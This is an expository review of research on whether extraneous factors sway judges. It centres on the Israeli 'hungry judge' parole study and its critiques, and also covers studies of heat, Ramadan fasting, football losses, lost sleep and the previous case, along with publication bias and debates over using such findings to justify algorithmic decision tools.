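Overall, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour 36% of the time. Danziger and colleagues counted a postponement as a rejection, because the prisoner stayed in prison, usually until another review about a month later. Postponements made up 48% of the rejections, so about a third of all rulings were final refusals. The rejections at the end of a session, when the success rate was nearly zero, may therefore have included postponements as well as final refusals.

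The pattern also appeared when Danziger and colleagues compared similar prisoners. They looked at men who had a rehabilitation plan and had never been in prison before, grouped by how long they had served. Depending on the group, men heard in the first three places in a session won between 52% and 63% of the time, while those in the last three won between 9% and 27%.

The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for each judge's general leniency, the seriousness of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, the rehabilitation plan, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. They also included a steady decline over the day and tested whether the first three cases in each of the three sessions did better than that decline would predict. Six of these nine positions clearly did. The effect was largest for the first case after lunch, whose odds of success (the chance of winning divided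 by the chance of losing) were about 18 times those of later cases in the same session.

Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges mentally, and that tired judges prefer the easier option of leaving things as they are. Consistent with this, favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.37 minutes against 5.21), and their written decisions were almost twice as long. The number of cases since the last break also predicted rulings better than the number of minutes did, which suggests that deciding cases mattered more than the passing of time. But the two numbers rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

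"Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions" does not claim to have shown that the judges were hungry. Every break included both food and rest, and nobody measured the judges' mood or mental energy. Kahneman, who edited the paper for its journal, went a little further in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, writing that fatigue and hunger probably both played a role.

### Whether the order was arbitrary

The fatigue explanation depends on the order of cases. If prisoners with weak cases tended to come last in a session, the success rate would fall during the session even if the judges never got tired.

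Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think that the order of cases was arbitrary. With rare exceptions, it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a separate room and left by another door, so they couldn't see how many cases had gone before or whether the judge had eaten. Neither the lawyers nor the board members surveyed knew that a prisoner's place in the order made a difference. The judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so they could not time a break to avoid a particular one. Prisoners heard late in a session did not have noticeably worse records or more serious crimes.

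Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a reply in the same journal. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and analysed both the original data and their own. According to their interviews, a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last in each session. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes their finding that about a third of prisoners had no lawyer and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had one. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first.

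This is a serious objection to the claim that the order was arbitrary. It also points to a gap in the original account, because lawyers' arrival times could not have determined when prisoners without lawyers appeared. But the difference between prisoners with and without lawyers cannot explain the whole decline. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, about a third of the decline in the original graph. For case order to explain the rest, lawyers would also have had to put their clients in order of merit fairly accurately.

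Danziger and colleagues replied that few lawyers had several clients on the same day. They denied that the boards grouped cases by prison, though they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. When they added legal representation to their model, a case's position and the meal breaks still predicted the ruling. However, Chatziathanasiou points out, as does Glöckner (2016) in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, that Danziger and colleagues did not report whether the effect became smaller. Lawyers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it remains unclear how much of it they explain.

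### Glöckner's simulation

The psychologist Andreas Glöckner showed that the success rate could fall within a session even if the order of cases were random and the judge never got tired. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to put off cases that would have ended in the prisoner's favour.

He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. Case lengths followed bell curves around the real averages, 7.37 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.21 for unfavourable ones, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The simulated judge decided every case correctly and worked in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case would not fit into the time left, the judge took a break and began the next session with it.

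Suppose five minutes remain. Only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. If the judge hears a case at all, the chance that it is a favourable one is

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

or about 13%, instead of the usual 36%. The same calculation for other amounts of time gives:

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Success rate among cases heard |
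|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 9% |

The effect is concentrated in the last few minutes of a session, but sessions contain different numbers of cases. The eighth case may be the last in one session and come well before the end in another. Averaging the cases at each position across sessions therefore produces a gradual decline.

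This also explains why the success rate jumps after a break. A case that doesn't fit in the last five minutes becomes the first case of the next session, and it has a 48% chance of a favourable ruling. In Glöckner's simulation, the success rate started at about 45% and fell to around zero, and the decline was significant in an ordinary statistical test.

How far the success rate falls depends on the assumed case lengths. The real lengths had a standard deviation of about 5 minutes, but Glöckner used 2 because a wider bell curve would have produced many cases of negative length. This made the lengths of favourable and unfavourable cases overlap less than they really did. He also tried a Weibull distribution, which is skewed, cannot go below zero and has a more realistic spread, and he reported similar conclusions. But with the settings he gives for it, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable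 ones fit into five minutes, so the success rate would be 28%. Even in the final moments it would not drop below 25%, apart from chance variation in small samples. A judge's planning could therefore produce a decline under either assumption, but the rate would come close to zero only with the narrower spread.

The simulation also assumes that the judge knows exactly how long the next case will take. Glöckner argues that a rough estimate is enough, and that a judge might get one from the thickness of the file, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case. They didn't control what happened in the room, so they may be wrong. But a judge who could only guess the length of the next case would produce a smaller decline than the one in the simulation.

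Glöckner therefore simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the time limit. The decline disappeared. It returned, at about 15 percentage points, when he made each ruling slightly similar to the one before and, like Danziger and colleagues in their original graph, left out the last 5% of the data from each session. They had left it out because few sessions lasted that long. The case that runs past the limit is more likely to be a long, favourable one, so leaving out the final cases removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones.

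The original data suggest that this omission had little effect on the result. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the data and redrew the graph with every position that had at least two cases. The success rate still fell from about 60% to about zero. It rose slightly at the very end of two sessions, but those rises came from only a handful of cases.

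Glöckner lists other facts that his account does not explain. The real success rate started at 65% rather than 45%. It was also high first thing in the morning, when the judge was unlikely to be hearing a case left over from the day before. He estimates that planning and the missing data could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, and allows that lawyers, fatigue or both may have contributed to the rest. He has shown that the graph is weak evidence of fatigue, but not that the judges planned their sessions this way.

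### The size of the effect

Some critics think the decline is too large for mental fatigue to have caused. Glöckner takes a fall from 65% to 5%, which changes the odds by a factor of (0.65 / 0.35) / (0.05 / 0.95), or about 35. Psychologists often express effects in standard deviations, and a standard formula converts this one to 1.96 standard deviations (the natural logarithm of 35, divided by 1.81). That is more than twice the average effect of anchoring, which is one of the stronger effects in psychology.

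The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Chatziathanasiou quotes, wrote that if hunger affected people as strongly as the parole study suggests, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Laboratory studies of mental depletion, the theory Danziger and colleagues had in mind, have found much smaller effects. After correcting for publication bias, one analysis put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. When 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

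Glöckner acknowledges that a day of real hearings is more tiring than a short laboratory task, so the laboratory figures don't set a firm limit on the effect of fatigue. They still make it much more likely that something besides fatigue contributed to the large decline, though they don't rule out that fatigue caused a smaller part of it.

Daljord and colleagues assumed that the order of cases was random and tested another prediction of the depletion theory. In Danziger and colleagues' version of the theory, granting a request takes more mental effort than refusing one. A judge who has just granted several requests should therefore be more tired, and less likely to grant the next, than a judge who has refused the same number.

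The data showed the opposite. In a model that treated all eight judges alike, each further case in a session multiplied the odds of success by about 0.66, but each earlier favourable ruling also multiplied them by about 1.43. If a session starts with a 60% chance of success, the next prisoner's chance is about 16% after five refusals and about 53% after five favourable rulings. For depletion to explain this, refusing requests would have to be exhausting and granting them almost effortless.

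If some judges' success rates fall faster than others', a model that assumes they all fall at the same rate can create a false link between earlier and later rulings. Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated separate patterns for each judge. Only one of the eight judges fitted all the theory's predictions, two clearly contradicted it, and the evidence on the other five was inconclusive.

Rulings would also come in runs if similar cases arrived together, as could happen if a board took one prison at a time or heard prisoners with lawyers first, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard described. Daljord and colleagues found no sign of this in the recorded details of the cases, but noted that they could not test for unrecorded differences. Their results are strong evidence against this version of depletion, though not against tiredness in general. A judge could tire from hearing any case, whatever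 the ruling, and then rely more on first impressions, but this theory is so loose that it could just as easily explain a rising success rate.

### New data from the same boards

Two of the original researchers, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, have since studied the parole boards again with two colleagues. For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new records from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They began with 2,360 cases and kept 804 rulings on new parole requests, leaving out postponements, requests about prison conditions, and deals the lawyers had made in advance.

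The success rate fell again, but only from about 60% to about 30%. After adjusting for the details of the case, the judge, the session and the day of the week, Meier and colleagues found that each place further back in the order reduced a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. At that rate, moving from first to eleventh would lower a prisoner's chance by about 14 points.

They suggest that the decline may be smaller because they included the last 5% of cases, which the original graph left out. That is unlikely to be the main reason, since Daljord and colleagues found the steep decline in the original data with those cases included. Postponements may be more important. The 2011 study counted them as rejections, and they made up about 31% of its rulings. In the new data, postponements became more common later in a session. Some of the original decline may therefore have come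 from judges postponing decisions rather than refusing parole.

The new data support Weinshall-Margel and Shapard on one point. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, but prisoners heard after the first three cases in a session were 17 percentage points less likely to have a lawyer than those in the first three. Even so, lawyers seem to explain little of the decline in the success rate. A prisoner with a lawyer was 18 points more likely to get parole than a similar prisoner without one, so a 17-point difference in representation would change the success rate by only about 3 points (0.17 × 18). The rate also fell both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

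Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges put off long cases until after a break, cases should be longer at the start of a session. They found no such pattern, but the test is fairly weak because the margin of error includes a drop in case length of about a quarter of a minute from each case to the next. A better test is to leave out the final case of every session, where planning should have its greatest effect. This hardly changed the result. The decline was also similar without the last five minutes of each session, and it became smaller but did not disappear when they left out the first three cases or the last three. Planning may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

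Unrecorded differences between prisoners are harder to rule out. Eleven characteristics other than legal representation, such as sentence length and behaviour in prison, were about the same throughout a session. Meier and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the decline. This is reassuring only if the unrecorded differences resemble the recorded ones. The judges had information that the researchers lacked, including expert opinions on the prisoner and whatever came up at the hearing.

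Data on which prisoners later returned to prison give some reason to doubt that the order of cases was random. Meier and colleagues treated the order as random to test whether parole prevents reoffending. With each place further back in the order, a prisoner was 1.4 percentage points less likely to get parole and 0.9 points more likely to be back in prison by 2013. If the order was random, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of parole, a reduction of about 64 percentage points in a prisoner's chance of returning. That is hard to believe, since only about 50% of the prisoners who served their full terms returned.

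The margin of error is wide, from 13 points to more than 100, so the true effect could be much smaller than estimated and quite believable. The prisoners whose release depended on timing may also have been unusually likely to reoffend if they stayed in prison. But one would also expect this result if prisoners heard later were worse risks and the judges could see this. In that case, some of the decline would reflect the facts of the cases rather than an extraneous factor.

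### Tests in other courts

In the largest test, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) analysed 96,318 arraignments held in a big American city from 2010 to 2015. The 41 judges chose between releasing newly arrested defendants without conditions and imposing a restriction, usually bail. Few defendants could pay bail on the spot, so those given bail generally went to jail.

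This court avoided some of the problems of the parole study. Lunch was from 1pm to 2:15pm and dinner from about 9:15pm to 10:15pm, so judges didn't choose their own breaks and had much less opportunity to put off a long case. The court also heard defendants roughly in order of arrest, but this order wasn't random, because different kinds of people are arrested at different times of day.

Between 9am and 11am, the release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points, but the mix of cases changed over the same hours, so the raw drop could overstate the effect of fatigue. After Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record, the type of lawyer, the judge and several other factors, the decline was about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and another 6 between 6pm and 9:15pm. The rate hardly changed in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

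The release rate did not recover after meals either. In the half hour after lunch it was 0.5 points higher than in the half hour before, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. The defendants in the two half hours were similar, so this comparison does not rely much on statistical adjustment. The result for dinner was almost the same, but it is less informative because some judges worked through the break. Lunch therefore cannot have had an effect in this court close to the roughly 60 points in the Israeli graph.

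Jail may not be the easy option in an arraignment in the way that refusal may be at a parole hearing, so Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether tired judges were more likely to go along with the prosecutor. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request, judges agreed with prosecutors about as often late in a session as early in it, and the rate did not change significantly after lunch. This is a rougher test, because judges may not have treated the prosecutor's request as a default. When prosecutors asked for bail, judges set it only 57% of the time, and usually for a smaller amount than requested.

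Differences between the judges were easier to find. Shroff and Vamvourellis compared 11 judges who had each seen at least 100 very similar cases. The defendants were all men with clean records who had been arrested for minor assault and had public defenders from the same agency. The judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. Subtracting chance variation leaves about 8.7 points, so two typical judges would differ by about 10 points. A defendant's chances of release therefore depended more on which judge was sitting than on whether the hearing was at 10am or just before lunch.

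Smaller studies have had mixed results. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) examined all the traffic cases that courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas, heard in 2019 and 2020. In arraignments, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning, but there was no such pattern in trials. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that fatigue may matter only in some settings, though trials usually demand more of a judge than arraignments do, so fatigue might be expected to affect them too.

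Shroff and Vamvourellis also describe Torres and Williams's study of 284 bail cases in New Jersey. It found some signs that fatigue affected the amount of bail and how much judges engaged with defendants, but none that it affected whether judges followed the prosecutor's recommendation. In a study of asylum judges that Meier and colleagues cite, applicants heard earlier in the day were less likely to win, the reverse of the Israeli pattern. Those judges heard no more than five cases a day, so they may have had little chance to get tired.

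Across these courts, there is some evidence that judges become slightly harsher during some sessions, but much less evidence that a meal reverses the change. None of the studies separates hunger from tiredness. Research on judges who fast during Ramadan can do this more directly.

### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar at the University of Münster, objects to how people use the parole study in debates about artificial intelligence. By October 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,415 works that cited the study. Many writers on AI and law use it to answer the worry that algorithms are biased, because almost any software looks like an improvement if judges deny parole when they are hungry. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, argued in 2017 that people who worry about biased algorithms overlook the biases of human judges, who rule much less favourably just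 before lunch.

Chatziathanasiou first objects that exaggerating human error distorts the comparison between judges and software. Programs such as COMPAS, which gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, have their own risks. A program may leave out race but use other facts correlated with it, and its workings may be a trade secret. Judges may also trust its scores too much, and experiments suggest that warning them about this does little good. Whether the program is worth using depends on how these risks compare with the errors it would prevent. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, it might have taken on the new risks without fixing a real problem.

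He calls this "problem gerrymandering", which means selecting evidence about a problem so that a favoured solution looks necessary. He thinks lawyers are easily persuaded by this study because it appeared in a prestigious journal, Kahneman endorsed it, and it confirms what many people already believe about judges. He recommends using a finding to justify changing the law only after other researchers have repeated it or pooled several studies of it.

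The second objection, which Chatziathanasiou raises, is that people should not use unreliable evidence to undermine the public support that courts need to stay independent. He reports that far-right politicians in Germany have already cited hungry judges in calling for harsher sentences and less money for the courts. This is a reason to be careful with the study, but it doesn't affect whether the findings are true.

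Chatziathanasiou also concludes that there is no hungry judge effect, which is more than the evidence supports. Glöckner said that his simulation did not rule one out, and the later parole data show a decline that neither lawyers nor planning seems to explain fully. But the effect is uncertain and probably much smaller than the famous graph suggests, which is enough to support Chatziathanasiou's case against relying on the study.

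He accepts that other evidence of human bias may justify software that helps judges decide. Disparity between judges would be a better argument for such software than hunger, because researchers have found this disparity in many courts and with several methods. If judges do get harsher as a session goes on, courts could try simpler remedies first. Meier and colleagues suggest requiring judges to take breaks, although in the American arraignment court even a 75-minute lunch break made no measurable difference.

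## Studies of fasting, heat, sleep, sport and the previous case

The Israeli judges chose when to take their breaks, and the order of the hearings may not have been random. Researchers can avoid both problems by checking whether rulings vary with something that judges and lawyers don't control, such as the weather. Courts usually set hearing dates long in advance, so nobody can arrange for weak cases to fall on hot days. The cases heard on hot and cool days should therefore be similar on average, much like the cases that a lottery assigns to different judges.

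Cases may differ between summer and winter or between Miami and Boston, so researchers usually compare hotter and cooler days in the same city and the same month of the year. They also adjust for the judge and the recorded facts of the case. They may also run placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with something that should have no effect, such as the next day's temperature.

This design detects only shifts that judges have in common. If heat made half the judges harsher and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the average effect would be zero even though heat was causing occasion noise.

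### Heat and asylum decisions

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. They reported that a 10°F (5.6°C) rise in outdoor temperature reduced decisions in the applicant's favour by 6.55%, although the judges worked in climate-controlled buildings. This is a relative reduction, equivalent to a fall of about 1.1 percentage points from an average approval rate of about 16%.

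Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, describes the checks that made the result look solid at first. The effect almost vanished when Heyes and Saberian used temperatures from a day earlier or later, or from the farthest weather station instead of the nearest. It remained when they left out winter cases, or the strictest and most lenient judges. They also found that California's parole board released fewer prisoners on hotter days.

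The legal scholar Holger Spamann then went through their data and code. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, lists several errors:

- Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from distant cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had readings from Arlington, Texas.
- The temperatures were averages from 6am to 4pm in Greenwich Mean Time, not local time. In Los Angeles in winter, those hours run from 10pm to 8am, so the readings came from the night before the hearing.
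- Heyes and Saberian adjusted for air pollution and dropped cases without a full set of readings. This removed every case from 2001, because they had no carbon monoxide data for that year.
- In 27% of the cases, the applicant had withdrawn or abandoned the claim, and Heyes and Saberian counted these as denials. (Roodman points out that this mistake should have made a real effect look smaller, not larger.)

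The table shows how the estimate changed as Spamann made his corrections, each row building on the one before.

| Version of the analysis | Effect of 10°F on the grant rate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Weather from the right places and times | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
| Cases without nearby pollution readings kept | −0.48 | −1.14 to 0.04 |
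| Only judges' grants and denials counted | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| Years 1990 to 2019, dated by hearing | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

The last version also corrects the dates. Heyes and Saberian had used the day the court completed the case, which a judge who decides in writing can choose. Spamann gave Roodman an example of how this could mislead. Some judges dislike refusing people to their faces, so they may write their denials later, and may do more of this writing on days too hot to go out. Denials would then be more common on hot days even if heat never changed a decision.

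In the longer period, which covers 606,754 cases, the effect that Heyes and Saberian reported disappears and the estimate has the opposite sign. The interval just includes zero, so Spamann does not conclude that warmth makes judges generous. He also examined 471,897 federal criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. A rise of 10°F changed the chance of prison by 0.12 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35, and had almost no effect on the length of prison terms.

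### The rejoinder and Roodman's review

Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, corrected several of the errors and acknowledged Spamann's evidence from other years, but maintained that their main results were "qualitatively unchanged". That claim depended on a new decision to leave out Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. A 10°F rise in temperature reduced the grant rate by 0.97 points without these applicants, but by only 0.37 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they were included.

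According to Roodman, Heyes and Saberian's main reason for the exclusion was a 1996 law that let people claim asylum from coercive population control, which in practice mostly meant China's one-child policy. They argued that these claims had different criteria and were easier to prove. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion over them, so heat could influence the result less.

If so, heat should have had little or no effect on decisions about Chinese applicants. But Roodman ran Heyes and Saberian's own model on those applicants alone and found a strong effect in the opposite direction. (If the overall figure is roughly a size-weighted average of the two groups, the effect for Chinese applicants must be about +1.5 points.) Judges also disagreed about Chinese claims as widely as about others, so they evidently had plenty of discretion.

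Roodman also tested the parole finding on new data. Heyes and Saberian's corrected model gave a fall of 3.6 points per 10°F in California for 2012 to 2015, but a fall of 0.4 points for 2016 to 2019, which is well within the margin of error.

He sided with Spamann and concluded that the only viable explanation for the original finding was "filtration". By this he means any process, deliberate or not, that favours striking results somewhere between the first analysis and the printed article. Heyes and Saberian had no publicly registered plan for their analysis, as far as he knows. Their model contained nine measures of weather and pollution, and in related studies they had treated pollution as the possible cause and temperature as a background factor. Roodman thinks they may have included all nine and then written about the one with the strongest result. If none of the nine had any effect and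 the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

or 37%. This cannot explain the original result on its own, because that estimate was almost four standard errors from zero, far beyond the usual threshold of about two. The coding errors must have contributed a good deal. Selection is a better explanation for the rejoinder's estimate, which barely passes the threshold and depends on an exclusion that the original article did not make. Roodman is inferring how the finding arose, since nobody outside the project knows which analyses Heyes and Saberian tried. The evidence against the finding itself is much stronger.

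Heat may still matter in other courts. Roodman cites a study in Texas that found fewer dismissals, longer sentences and higher fines on days above 90°F, and one in India that found more convictions in hotter weather. A third, in New South Wales, found essentially no effect. The two studies that found an effect have not had the kind of scrutiny that Spamann gave to the asylum data.

### Fasting during Ramadan

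Muslims who observe Ramadan neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset for a month. *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) found that Muslim judges convicted fewer people when the daily fast was longer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh, as the popular account of the parole study has it.

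Ramadan follows the lunar calendar, so it moves through the seasons over the years, and a summer fast is longer than a winter one. The length also depends on latitude, and on the same day it can differ by up to two hours between the far north and the far south of India. Mehmood and colleagues used these differences to estimate how an extra hour of fasting affects acquittals, after allowing for Ramadan itself and the ordinary effect of longer days. Non-Muslim judges could serve as a placebo group because courts in both countries assign cases at random, subject to workload.

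| Judges | Cases | Change in acquittal rate per extra hour, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Muslim | 3,849 | +4.2 | 0.1 to 8.3 |
| Pakistan, non-Muslim | 1,997 | +1.2 | −4.3 to 6.7 |
| India, Muslim | 19,995 | +6.7 | −0.5 to 14.0 |
| India, non-Muslim | 352,057 | +3.2 | −1.2 to 7.7 |

The estimate for Muslim judges is just significant in Pakistan and just short of significance in India. In the placebo comparison, the estimates for Muslim and other judges differ by 3.0 points in Pakistan and 3.5 in India, but the standard errors of those differences are about 3.2 and 4.3, if the two groups' estimates are independent. The table therefore does not establish that Muslim judges responded more to longer fasts than other judges did.

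Mehmood and colleagues also compared the two groups of Indian judges, in separate analyses for Muslim and non-Muslim litigants. In both analyses, the two groups differed by almost exactly zero in how they responded to an extra hour. The researchers take this as a sign that fasting does not make judges favour their own religion. But the result is hard to reconcile with their main finding, because if Muslim judges became more lenient than their colleagues, the difference should appear for at least one group of litigants.

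The effect is larger in a simpler comparison of Ramadan with other months. Muslim judges in India acquitted about 20 percentage points more often during Ramadan, while non-Muslim judges showed no such change. However, the effect of longer fasts in India seemed to last for several months after Ramadan. That pattern was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing the leniency to the fast.

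The extra acquittals did not seem to be mistakes. With each additional hour of fasting, the share of Muslim judges' appealed rulings that higher courts overturned fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 22%. Acquitted defendants were also no more likely to face a new case, though Mehmood and colleagues identified repeat defendants by matching names, which is a rough method. An irrelevant influence can therefore change rulings without obviously making them worse.

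The idea of clemency in the Ramadan ritual may explain the leniency. *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a news report on the study, quotes a comment comparing this idea to the Christmas spirit among Christians. In the same report, Mehmood said the judges he spoke to in Pakistan all agreed that during Ramadan "we are too lenient". Ramadan also involves prayer and self-restraint, and it can disrupt sleep, so the study cannot isolate the effect of hunger. Perhaps hunger does make judges harsher, but the ritual has a larger effect in the other direction. Either way, the study does not support the idea that a hungry judge will necessarily be harsh.

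Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the original code, found no errors and got the same numbers. For Pakistan, the result held when Wu used different control variables and when Wu allowed for similarities between rulings by the same judge. When Wu instead allowed for similarities between rulings made in the same month, the margin of error grew and the result was no longer statistically significant.

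That last test deserves some weight because cases from one Ramadan in one district share almost the same length of fast, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence about fasting than a thousand cases spread over many years. Wu still judges the fasting finding robust. It has held up better than the heat finding, but it has not been tested on a large set of new cases, which is the test the heat finding failed most clearly.

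### Football losses and juvenile sentences

The Louisiana State University (LSU) football team has a devoted following across the state. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, asked whether the team's unexpected defeats affected the sentences judges gave to young offenders. They used bookmakers' predictions to measure what fans expected, and counted a defeat as an upset if LSU had been favoured by at least four points. Since the predictions already reflect how good the two teams are, whether LSU then wins or loses is largely luck.

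The sample contained 9,234 juveniles whom 209 judges sentenced for a first offence between 1996 and 2012. Each was sentenced in the working week after a Saturday with or without a game. Sentences were 32 days longer after an upset loss than after an expected win, a difference of about 6% of the 514-day average. The standard error was 13 days, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 58 days. Judges were no more likely to choose custody over probation after an upset loss. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close. The results of other prominent college teams made no difference either.

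The effect was larger among judges who had been undergraduates at LSU, which supports disappointment as the cause. The ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* gives figures from an earlier draft, in which judges who had attended LSU added 74 days to sentences. Eren and Mocan also found that black defendants bore most of the increase, which would mean the football results caused bias as well as noise.

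But LSU had only 14 upset losses on Saturdays in those years, and judges sentenced only 781 juveniles in the weeks that followed. Anything else unusual about a few of those weeks could distort the estimate, though Eren and Mocan got similar results when they allowed for cases from the same week being alike. The state also keeps no record of juveniles whom judges find not guilty. If judges convicted more or fewer juveniles after a defeat, the ones they sentenced in those weeks would not be comparable with those sentenced in other weeks.

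Chen reports a related effect in 22,282 asylum cases heard the day after a professional football game. Applicants were 3.7 percentage points more likely to get asylum if the team had won than if it had lost. The effect was only about half a point for applicants with a lawyer present. Legal representation might therefore be a remedy, but the evidence that lawyers make the difference does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result also does not fully replicate the Louisiana study, where only unexpected defeats had a clear effect.

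### Lost sleep

When the clocks go forward in spring, people lose an hour on Saturday night, and many are still short of sleep on Monday. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) compared federal sentences from 1992 to 2003 on those Mondays with sentences on the Mondays just before and after. They reported that sentences on the "sleepy" Mondays were about 5% longer. If sleep made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only 0.5% of the time.

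Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that this number came from a different model than the one the article described. The described model is better in theory, but its result was not significant. Even with the model that produced the number, the effect became much smaller and lost significance once Spamann accounted for the fact that judges also decide whether to impose prison at all. Cho and colleagues had noted that the difference was not significant without their control variables. Spamann also found no trace of the effect in data from 2004 to 2016.

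### The previous case

A judge's previous ruling is another extraneous factor if the order of cases is unrelated to their strength. After a coin has landed heads several times in a row, many people feel that tails is due, although the chance is still one half, an error psychologists call the gambler's fallacy. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue looked for something similar in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A judge who has just granted asylum may feel that another strong claim is unlikely to follow so soon, or may worry about seeming too lenient.

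In 106,071 asylum decisions, judges were 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one, depending on the statistical controls. If judges grant 30% of claims, then 30% of cases follow a grant, so a 1.6-point drop in those cases would change about one ruling in 200 overall.

Across the three professions, the pattern was stronger after a run of similar decisions, when the two cases were alike or close in time, and among less experienced people. This fits the gambler's fallacy, but Chen and colleagues could not fully rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak after a strong one. The Israeli parole rulings had the opposite pattern, with each favourable decision making the next more likely, so the previous case does not shift all judges' rulings in the same direction.

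### Why striking results reach print

Researchers, editors and universities all have reasons to prefer a surprising effect to no effect. Roodman notes that other researchers cite significant results more often, that editors want articles people will cite, and that universities hire and promote on the strength of publications. The New South Wales study that found no effect of heat appeared in a journal called *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*. (Heyes has himself done important research on this kind of selection.)

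Selection can exaggerate a real effect as well as produce a false one. Suppose some factor lowers the grant rate by 0.3 points, and 100 teams study it with a standard error of 0.5 points each, about the precision of Heyes and Saberian's rejoinder. An estimate must be nearly a point from zero to count as significant. About nine of the teams will find a significant fall, and their estimates will average about 1.2 points, four times the true figure. The average over all 100 teams would be right, but a reader who sees only the significant results will greatly overestimate the effect, even if no team did anything wrong.

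A single researcher can get the same result by trying many analyses. Roodman retells a 1957 demonstration in which LaMont Cole generated 120 random numbers and treated them as hourly measurements of a unicorn's metabolism. Cole averaged them over a 24-hour day and found no clear rhythm. He then tried a 23-hour cycle, on the grounds that the moon rises later each night, and smoothed the data. The unicorn's metabolism now peaked at 3am. Each step had a respectable justification, and a reader who saw only the final graph would not have known about the failed attempt.

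Researchers can easily search court records for irrelevant influences, because the records can be linked to almost anything with a date or a name. Chen's article alone describes research on defendants' birthdays, presidential elections, the sound of lawyers' voices and shared initials. In the initials study, defendants whose first name began with the same letter as the judge's received 8% longer sentences. Some of these effects may be real, but unless researchers publish their plans before they see the data, readers cannot know how many other factors they tried first.

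Published checks of earlier findings are also a selected sample. Roodman suspects that Spamann's comment on heat was published largely because it found no effect, since confirming the original would have been less interesting. The failures of the heat and sleep findings therefore don't show that most findings of this kind are false. Wu's largely favourable report on the Ramadan study appeared in a series from the Institute for Replication, which exists to promote replication.

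### How the effects compare with the gaps between judges

Even if the heat finding had been right, temperature would have mattered much less to applicants than which judge heard their case. Spamann reports that grant rates among the middle half of asylum judges span more than 20 percentage points, after adjusting for nationality and the other factors in his model. At 1.07 points per 10°F, moving an applicant from the strict end of that range to the generous end would raise the chance of a grant as much as a temperature drop of over 180°F.

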